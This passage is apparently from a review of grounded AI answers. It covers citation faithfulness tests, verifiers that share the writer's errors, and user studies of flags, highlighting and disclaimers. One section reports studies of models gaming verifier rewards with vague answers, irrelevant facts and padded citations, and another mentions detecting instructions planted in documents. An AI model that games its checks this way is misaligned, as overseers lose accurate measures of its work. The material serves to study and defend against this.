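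Human review works best here if the reviewer reads the whole answer against the question, because checking citations one by one misses the same problems the verifier misses. The remaining problems are mostly with emphasis. An answer that mentions a serious risk in its last sentence can still give readers the wrong impression, and reviewers may disagree about whether it does.

### Citations to passages that the model did not use

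Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, whose passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model also relied on. Testing for faithfulness means changing the documents and watching what happens. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition:

- If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence.
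- If someone adds irrelevant text to the documents, the citations should stay where they are.

The second test used Command R+, a 2024 model built to answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, added it to a different document and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

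Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control shows that the 55% figure is hard to interpret, because a document that the model already cites for something else will usually appear among its citations with or without a planted phrase. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero. With a planted phrase, the model cited these passages in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

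In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. They acknowledge that such results may have another explanation. Because the planted words are in the passage, the model may simply be following its instruction to answer from the passages.

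*Removing parts of the documents.* A more general way to test reliance is to take sentences away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues describe a method for this in *ContextCite* (2024):

1. A program splits the supplied documents into sentences and makes a random selection, in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
2. It gives the model the question and only the selected sentences, then computes the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement again.
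3. It repeats this with other random selections, usually 32 in all.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *v* is 1 if its sentence was present and 0 if it was missing. Each weight *w* estimates how much that sentence contributed to the statement. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which is reasonable because most statements depend on only a few sentences. For the same reason, 32 selections can be enough for documents with around 100 sentences.

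In an invented example, the handbook assistant writes that the policy was revised in 2025. The probability of that statement is 0.95 with the revision date present and 0.10 without it, which gives the date a weight of about 5.1. If the model had learned the date in training, removing it might lower the probability only to 0.93, for a weight of about 0.4. Source 1 supports the statement in both cases, but only the first weight shows that the model relied on the source.

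The same weights can expose instructions hidden in a document to manipulate AI systems. In a test on Llama-3-8B, the planted instruction had the highest weight in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it had the highest weight in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks. One of the two missed attacks made only a small change, adding "10-ball" to an answer about a pool player who had won the world championship at 9-ball.

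*ContextCite* can also miss sources. If two pages contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, so both may get low weights. The method can also miss the source when a statement depends on an earlier one. For example, once the model has written that a man was born in 1990, it can work out that he is 34 without the document, so the age gets no source. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although one set of runs covers every statement in it. To limit this computation, a product could run the test only when a reader asks for it.

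In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the statement as coming from memory. The share of statements from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest they tested and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of these statements had citations, about the same as for the other statements.

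Part of this may be healthy scepticism, since most readers would want a model to reject an absurd date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's date but said it looked wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect statements from memory without changing the documents:

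| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Support score from an entailment model, average of six models | 0.51 |
| *ContextCite*, on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 |
| Change in the model's certainty about the value when the passages are removed, average of six models | 0.79 |

They argue that support scores fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in normal use, but their experiment doesn't show it, because they had removed the original value from every passage. A good verifier should therefore have rejected these citations. The entailment model scored them higher than the others, which looks more like a failure to detect mismatched dates.

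The best signal is still too weak to use for flagging. Its AUC was measured at the exact position of the disputed value, which would not be available to a live system. For Qwen2.5-7B, scoring every number in the answer lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.67. If a false flag is as bad as a missed case, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. The highest share of correct flags for any of the six models was 45%.

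The signal also measures what the model can recall without documents more than what it used to write its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without documents for 220 statements, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

For now, testing the whole system is more useful than flagging individual citations. Before a company relies on its assistant to follow handbook updates, it can change 12 weeks of paid leave to 13 in a test copy of the handbook, then ask the assistant about leave. If the answer is still 12, the assistant isn't using the document. Source ratings and ordinary human review won't reveal this, because the answer matches the passage in the original handbook.

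### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Suppose source 1 reads "16 weeks of leave, 12 at full pay" and doesn't give the rate for the other four weeks. A model trained on many such policies may state as fact that those weeks are unpaid. A verifier with similar training may pass the claim, even though the source doesn't support it.

A check is much weaker when the verifier makes the same errors as the writer. At the 5% error rate and 90% catch rate used earlier, 0.5% of statements would be wrong and unflagged. If the verifier shares the writer's misunderstanding in half of the errors and misses a tenth of the rest, it misses 55% of them, and 2.75% of statements would be wrong and unflagged.

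Two papers suggest that a model checking an answer can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, two leading models agreed with each other far more than with the human labels. Chen and colleagues gave the language model they used to judge factual accuracy web search results to check each claim against, because the judge can hallucinate too. This helps when the error comes from memory, but not when both models misread the same page.

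A judge may also favour text that resembles its own output. To test for this, a team can have the judge's own model and another model reword the same human-labelled statements. If the judge passes more of the unsupported statements when its own model reworded them, the team should use a different judge to check that model's answers.

Changing the type of check usually helps more than using a larger verifier of the same type. A program that compares numbers in the statement and the passage doesn't rely on assumptions about parental leave, although it would miss this particular error. A model from another developer is a weaker safeguard, because developers train on much of the same web text. People should therefore check some of the statements that every verifier passed, though they will still miss errors that come from misconceptions so common that they share them.

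### Models that learn to pass the check

Developers sometimes use a verifier's score as a reward in training. The model then gets better at earning high scores, which does not always make it more accurate. For example, source 1 strongly supports the statement "Employees get some paid parental leave." That statement is less likely to fail the check than "12 of the 16 weeks are paid", but it is also less useful.

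Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only precision led to shorter, less detailed answers. An answer with a single correct fact has 100% precision, while one with 45 correct facts out of 50 has only 90%. Adding a reward for detail let models raise their score with accurate facts that didn't address the question. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it correctly called him an immigration attorney and then listed many accurate facts about immigration law.

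Their solution combines three rewards:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims. *B* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of overall quality. With the first term alone, the single fact now scores 0.50 and the longer answer 0.88. Chen and colleagues report that their trained model's rate of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts.

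Amatya and colleagues got less encouraging results when they retrained a model with this reward. In 36% of the model's biographies, they found claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. They used only a tenth of the original training, so the result is not a full test of the method. Another of the five methods gave a model partial credit for declining to answer, and the published version of that model declined most of the questions in one test.

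A model can also pass a check by adding unnecessary citations. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program can compute exactly which facts decided each case, so they could measure the true quality of every explanation. When they rewarded the model for citing enough facts to settle the decision, its score on that reward reached 0.94, but true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training with the exact measure raised true quality to 0.87.

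A citation verifier that tests all the passages together has the same weakness, because a model can pass by citing every source for every sentence. Testing each passage alone, and then the others without it, as described earlier, would expose the extra citations.

A stronger verifier delays the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak verifier, the rate of undeserved credit on medical questions started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, according to a separate panel of judges. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

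Teams can look for weaknesses in a verifier before they start training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that checked only for sufficient facts preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and one that checked only the final decision did no better than chance. This test predicted the kind of damage training would do, although the amount varied between runs. A similar test for citations could compare a precise statement with a vague one, and one good citation with five unnecessary ones.

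Even without training, a system that writes ten answers and shows the one with the fewest flags favours errors that its verifier misses. The same happens when a developer keeps rewriting the prompt until the flags disappear. It helps to use a separate verifier for the flags that readers see, as long as nobody uses its scores to choose or train the answers. Source ratings don't address the problem, because these errors can occur even when the sources are excellent. After each round of training or prompt changes, people need to label a fresh sample that includes unflagged statements, because the remaining errors are the ones the old verifier was worst at finding.

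## How do readers respond to reliability indicators and warnings?

A flag on the handbook's 16 weeks of paid leave helps an employee only if they notice it and then check source 1 or ask somebody. Researchers have tested flags and warnings on people but measured different things. Some recorded whether people made the right decision, and others whether they checked a source. Many only asked how much people trusted an answer or which display they preferred. The decision matters most to the reader, but a display can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

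### Ways of showing doubt

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Coloured text | Red or orange behind doubtful words, sometimes with green behind the rest |
| Marks on citations | A coloured underline or symbol that shows how well the source matches |
| Numbers | A score such as 0.45 beside a phrase |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but…" before a statement |
| General disclaimer | The same warning on every answer |
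| Evidence beside the answer | A link, a passage from the source or an explanation |
| Removal | A gap or a vaguer phrase in place of the doubtful text |

ChatGPT uses a general disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" (Do and Geyer, 2025, *Hide or Highlight*). Google's longer note about AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, explains how they work and lists pros and cons (Li and Aral, 2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*). Perplexity and Google also link to full pages, while Elicit, a research assistant, shows passages that closely match its answers (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's checking service for developers can block a weak response. Disclaimers and links don't show which statement is most likely to be wrong, so most experiments on flags use prototypes instead of these products.

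### Highlighting and correct decisions

The best evidence that highlighting improves decisions comes from Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues' *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). In spring 2023, they showed people pairs of SUVs and asked which had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time on easy comparisons, and the people using the GPT-3.5 tool took about half as long.

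In the last comparison, the task required the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the seats down, but the language model often gave the figure with the seats up. Accuracy was 93% in the group using the search engine and 47% in the group using the language model. Nobody who received a wrong response asked again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's output even though it is wrong.

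The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people. They all used GPT-3, an older model chosen because it exposed its token probabilities. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only these red marks, another also saw green marks on the remaining measurements, and a third saw plain text. The groups did about equally well on two easy comparisons. On a hard one, the results were:

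| Display | Correct choices | Average reliability rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |

With about 40 people in each group, the true gain from two colours could be from about 12 to 52 percentage points. The groups are also too small to show whether the green marks added anything. Even with highlighting, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. People who saw plain text did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the false measurements favoured the wrong car.

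The gain came mostly from people who asked follow-up questions. On the hard comparison, 31 people in the groups that saw highlighting began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, and 15 of them then asked a useful follow-up question. On the easy comparison just before it, only 5 of 24 did so. Of the 19 people who saw plain text and began the same way, only two followed up on either comparison.

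In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who asked again usually got the right figures, because the researchers had put the true measurements in the model's prompt for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. In ordinary use, asking again may produce the same mistake, so an employee who sees a red mark on "16 weeks" needs to open the handbook instead.

How much colours help readers also depends on what they are based on. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting helped programmers more when it showed how likely they were to edit a piece of code than when it showed the model's own probabilities. This is a reason to base the colours in a grounded answer on calibrated estimates for citations and statements instead of on raw token probabilities.

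### Why trust can fall while decisions improve

Li and Aral tested several displays on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccination. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it. Highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share.

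Li and Aral's experiment doesn't quite support their claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, because it never tested highlights on confident text alone. Some answers had orange marks on uncertain text, and others had these plus green marks on confident text. Trust fell less with both colours than with orange only, so the green marks may have offset part of the drop.

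These results are compatible with the car experiment, because a person who trusts an answer less may check it and make a better decision. Reliability ratings there were also slightly lower with highlighting, and lowest with red marks alone. Those differences were not statistically significant, but groups of 40 are too small to detect a modest drop that would show up among thousands of people.

The participants also had different options. A person comparing cars could ask again and find the right answer, whereas Li and Aral's participants only rated what they read. Many of the questions they saw were policy debates with no agreed answer, such as whether immigration takes or creates jobs. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw the same text without it. Some may have dismissed a doubtful answer instead of checking it.

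Li and Aral designed the displays to be independent of the information in the answers, so their experiment can't show whether trust fell more for false statements than for true ones. A drop in trust is useful if it makes the employee doubt the claim about 16 weeks of paid leave, but harmful if they also doubt the correct revision date.

Highlighting can also raise trust. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants compared an answer containing deliberate errors with a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They saw the answer first without marks, then in six displays that coloured all of it, coloured only the parts scoring below 0.5, or added numbers. Each style came in two versions, marking either whole phrases or separate terms.

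Trust was higher with marks in nearly every case. In the second study, for example, it rose from 2.75 to 3.67 out of 7 when every phrase had a colour. Participants had often noticed errors in the plain answer, and seeing those errors marked may have reassured them. Trust fell among the few who had first thought the answer accurate. Do and colleagues suggest that the marks brought trust closer to the right level. But part of the change may be a statistical effect, because people who first give unusually high or low ratings tend to give less extreme ones later.

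Ratings of how easy it was to check the answer were less consistent:

| Display | Ease in study 1 (1–7) | Ease in study 2 (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Colour on every phrase | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Colour on every term | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Number on every term | 4.32 | 3.57 |

People liked colour on every phrase best in both studies, but it made checking significantly easier only in the first. The text in the first study had ten marked terms. The second study had 17 in a medical answer and 39 in an answer about human resources, which probably made the text harder to read. Neither study asked people to make a decision, so the results are better evidence of which designs people like than of which prevent mistakes.

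### Whether readers check citations

Citations make an answer look more reliable even when the citations are faulty. In Li and Aral's experiment, references that were broken, invented or otherwise wrong raised trust about as much as valid ones. The increase was larger for people without a college degree.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers, which had no citations, one or five. Some people got links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds raised trust, but the random links raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

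The two experiments' results probably differ because the bad citations were more obvious in one than in the other. A random link from another person's question is often plainly off topic, whereas an invented reference can look like a real source on the right subject. The "valid" links in Ding and colleagues' experiment came from a search and may not have supported the answer, so the experiment compares relevant links with random ones. It doesn't show whether people notice when a relevant page doesn't support the answer.

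Ding and colleagues found that people checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, counting a check whenever somebody moved the mouse over a citation to see its address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as answers without citations. People who checked generally gave lower ratings, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

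Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as trust. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

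| Added to Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but people who saw them were still wrong more than two thirds of the time when Theta was wrong. Whether sources work better alone or with explanations depends on how accurate the assistant is. If the rates in the table stayed the same, sources alone would produce more correct decisions when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would miss more of the assistant's errors with both.

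People opened a source about a quarter of the time when one was available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links were real and generally led to accurate information, so the benefit would probably be smaller with the citations in many live systems.

Contradictions within the text also served as a warning. Theta's explanation for the Brazil question put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of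 this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. For the handbook, it could display "16 weeks paid" next to "12 weeks paid" from source 1.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to assistants in ordinary conversations, outside experiments. They used a language model to classify the reactions in 489,283 pairs of assistant answers and user replies from 2023 to 2025. About three quarters of the replies responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of these, 28.7% asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

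That figure is higher than the rates for opening citations, but it measures what people wrote in their replies. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the person is asking the same model that wrote the answer. The records contain no clicks and no searches outside the chat, and the classification covers only people who replied.

Answers in these records often referred to sources without linking to them. Of the answers that preceded a reply to a checkable claim, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw. Expressions of uncertainty were more common before both checking and disputing, and slightly more common before checking than disputing. This correlation doesn't show that uncertain wording caused people to check.

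### A passage or a model's explanation

A system that flags a citation can show the reader the relevant passage or a model's explanation. Irons and colleagues compared the two in an experiment in which 162 people judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each answer under the BM25 search formula, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

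| Help available | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given a model's explanation caught only about half as many errors as those given paragraphs. They made up for this by accepting nearly all the correct answers, which were most of the test, while people given paragraphs rejected about 16% of them.

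Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model that wrote these explanations to justify each answer rather than check it, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A verifier with neutral instructions might mislead people less, but readers can still easily accept a persuasive explanation without looking at the source.

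The explanations also raised trust in the answers to 5.4 out of 7, from 4.1 with full articles, although people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the articles or the paragraphs. The explanations affected acceptance most for lists and summaries, which take the most work to check. For these answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation. A flag on a simple fact, such as the number of paid weeks, can therefore link to one passage, but a flag on a summary should also make the whole page easy to open.

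### Indicators in longer pieces of work

People who are writing or editing have other work to do besides checking. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a detailed display on 26 NASA researchers. The display split answers and source papers into separate claims, matched the answers with evidence, and marked unsupported claims and relevant points the answers left out. In two tasks of about 20 minutes, the researchers edited drafts about Mars exploration written by a language model, once with this display and once with ordinary source citations.

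Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with the detailed display, and usability ratings fell from 5.05 to 4.48, but editing barely changed. On a scale where 1 means the researcher left the draft's wording unchanged, the average was 0.75 with the detailed display and 0.73 with citations.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the researchers lacked the time and attention to act on their doubts. The study's measure counts changed words and doesn't show whether the edits corrected errors. Restyling a paragraph would affect it far more than correcting one important figure.

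A simpler display instead increased trust. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that quoted documents about climate change. In one version, a green, yellow or red underline showed how closely each quotation matched its source, and clicking the quotation opened the source at that place. Trust was 5.11 out of 7 with these features and 4.58 without them. About 94% of the quotations were underlined in green, which may help explain the increase.

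Xu and colleagues report that people looked at citations six times as often as with the plain version, moving the mouse over them 21.35 times on average instead of 3.46. But nearly all of these movements were over the coloured underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Movements over the ordinary citation numbers fell from about 90 in total to 30. They also report in the abstract that people viewed more sources, but the increase from 1.77 to 2.58 views per person was not statistically significant. Only views of under 30 seconds clearly increased.

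The colours guided readers' attention. People who used both the underlines and the citation numbers hovered over each low-confidence quotation 3.24 times on average, and over each high-confidence one 0.86 times. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 yellow and red quotations by hand and found that 79 were wrong. They did not check the 1,256 green ones, so it is unknown what share of the wrong quotations were flagged yellow or red. A green underline shows only that the quoted words match the source, so it can appear beside a claim that the quotation doesn't support.

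### Showing weak statements or hiding them

A system that has found a probable error could remove it instead of leaving the reader to deal with it. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study in which programmers wondered why an AI tool displayed text it had marked as a likely mistake. Do and Geyer tested the alternatives on 148 IBM employees, who read biographies written by ChatGPT and judged whether statements about the person were correct. Participants could check the person's Wikipedia page. About 43% of the facts in the original biographies were false.

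| Display | Correct judgements | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Orange on false text | 66% | 3.23 |
| Blue on true text | 78% | 3.31 |
| False text removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False text made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

For example, the vague version changed "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Both ways of hiding false text led to significantly better judgements than orange highlighting. But neither was significantly better than the original text, and highlighting was not significantly worse than it, so the experiment doesn't prove that highlighting harms decisions.

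The low score for orange is still surprising, because the marks came from human labels, which Do and Geyer treated as perfect. Anyone who took orange to mean "false" should have judged nearly every statement correctly. Some people may have misunderstood the colour or paid little attention to it. People shown the orange marks also opened the Wikipedia page less often, in 37% of tasks compared with 56% to 60% for the other displays, though this difference could be due to chance.

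Hiding works best when the system is nearly always right about what to hide. Even the lenient verifier in the earlier example raised more false flags than correct ones, so deleting every flagged statement would mostly remove statements with good citations. The participants in this experiment knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice missing facts. Do and Geyer also corrected the vague sentences by hand, which a live system can't do.

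In the handbook example, deleting the sentence about 16 weeks or making it vague would leave the employee without a figure to plan around. A flag reading "source 1 lists 12 paid weeks" would show the error and help the employee correct it. Keeping the statement visible also lets someone who knows the policy overrule a false flag.

Deletion makes more sense for a minor detail that the reader cannot check. As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest hiding doubtful text but revealing it when the reader moves the mouse over it. Most people interviewed before the experiment wanted at least a small mark where text had been removed. Do and Geyer do not recommend hiding errors for high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

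### Hedged wording and general disclaimers

A system can express doubt in the wording of its answer. Do and Geyer summarise an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance and improved people's answers. Spatharioti and colleagues, describing the same research, note that the exact wording matters. Hedges need no colours or symbols, so they still work when somebody copies the answer into an email.

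Linguistic calibration means matching the strength of the wording to the chance that a statement is right. For a grounded answer, the system should estimate that chance using the retrieved evidence as well, since a model can sound confident when its citation is bad. It could state the revision date plainly if the estimated chance is 0.96 and hedge the claim about 16 paid weeks if it is 0.45. The hedge should name the part in doubt. "The policy offers 16 weeks of leave, but I could not confirm that all of them are paid" is more useful than "The policy may offer 16 weeks of paid leave." People understand words such as "probably" differently, so a team has to test the wording on its own readers.

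Evidence on general disclaimers is mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention an experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective. In Li and Aral's experiment, Google's longer note about AI Overviews had no average effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it also describes how Google uses high-quality web results to reduce errors. The same disclaimer on every answer can make readers more careful in general, but it gives them no reason to check the 16 weeks before the revision date in particular.

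### False flags and fatigue

Older research on alarms in aircraft, hospitals and other workplaces found that people respond less often or more slowly when many alarms are false. The same could happen with citation flags, since most flags can be false when errors are rare. None of the experiments described here tested this by giving people a realistic mix of correct and false flags for weeks. Do and Geyer's flags were always right, the car experiment had only three tasks, and Xu and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour and used very accurate warnings.

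The language model studies show that too many marks can make a display unpleasant to use. Numbers on every term made answers harder to check in Do and colleagues' second study, and *PaperTrail* users found the detailed display less usable. These problems appeared within one session, so they are evidence of clutter rather than fatigue, which may take longer to develop. A team could look for fatigue by recording how often readers open flagged sources in their first week and again after three months. It would also need to record how many of the flags were right, because readers have good reason to ignore flags that are often wrong.

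### Trust in text without a flag

Flags can also make readers too confident in statements that aren't flagged. In research on social media, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. An employee might likewise see one flag in an answer about leave and assume that the system has checked and approved the rest.

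Evidence from language models is indirect. The higher trust in Xu and colleagues' experiment applied to the whole assistant, and one participant mentioned that seeing a score of 100% increased their trust. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, an explanation supposedly written by a second AI led people to accept more wrong answers. Irons and colleagues link this result to older automation research, which found that people become less able to detect errors when a machine recommends a decision than when it only gathers information. A direct test would put errors in unflagged text and compare how often people accept them with and without flags elsewhere in the answer.

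Li and Aral's results suggest that the effect doesn't always dominate, because answers with only orange marks lost more trust than answers with both colours. But people rated each answer as a whole, so they may have doubted the answer overall and still believed the unmarked sentences more than before.

The harm from checking only flagged citations would depend on how many bad citations the verifier catches and how many citations the reader would otherwise check. Suppose a reader checks a random half of all citations and always notices a bad one, so they find 50% of the bad citations. If they switch to checking only flagged citations and the verifier catches 37% of the bad ones, as it did for contradictions in SciFact at Goo and colleagues' 90% threshold, they will find fewer. A reader who would otherwise check only a tenth of the citations would find more bad ones with the same flags.

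For this reason, a green tick needs stronger evidence than a red flag. If a team has measured only how often its flags are right, it has no basis for marking everything else as reliable. Leaving unflagged statements in plain text with a short note, such as "No problem found in the cited passage", is more accurate than adding a tick.
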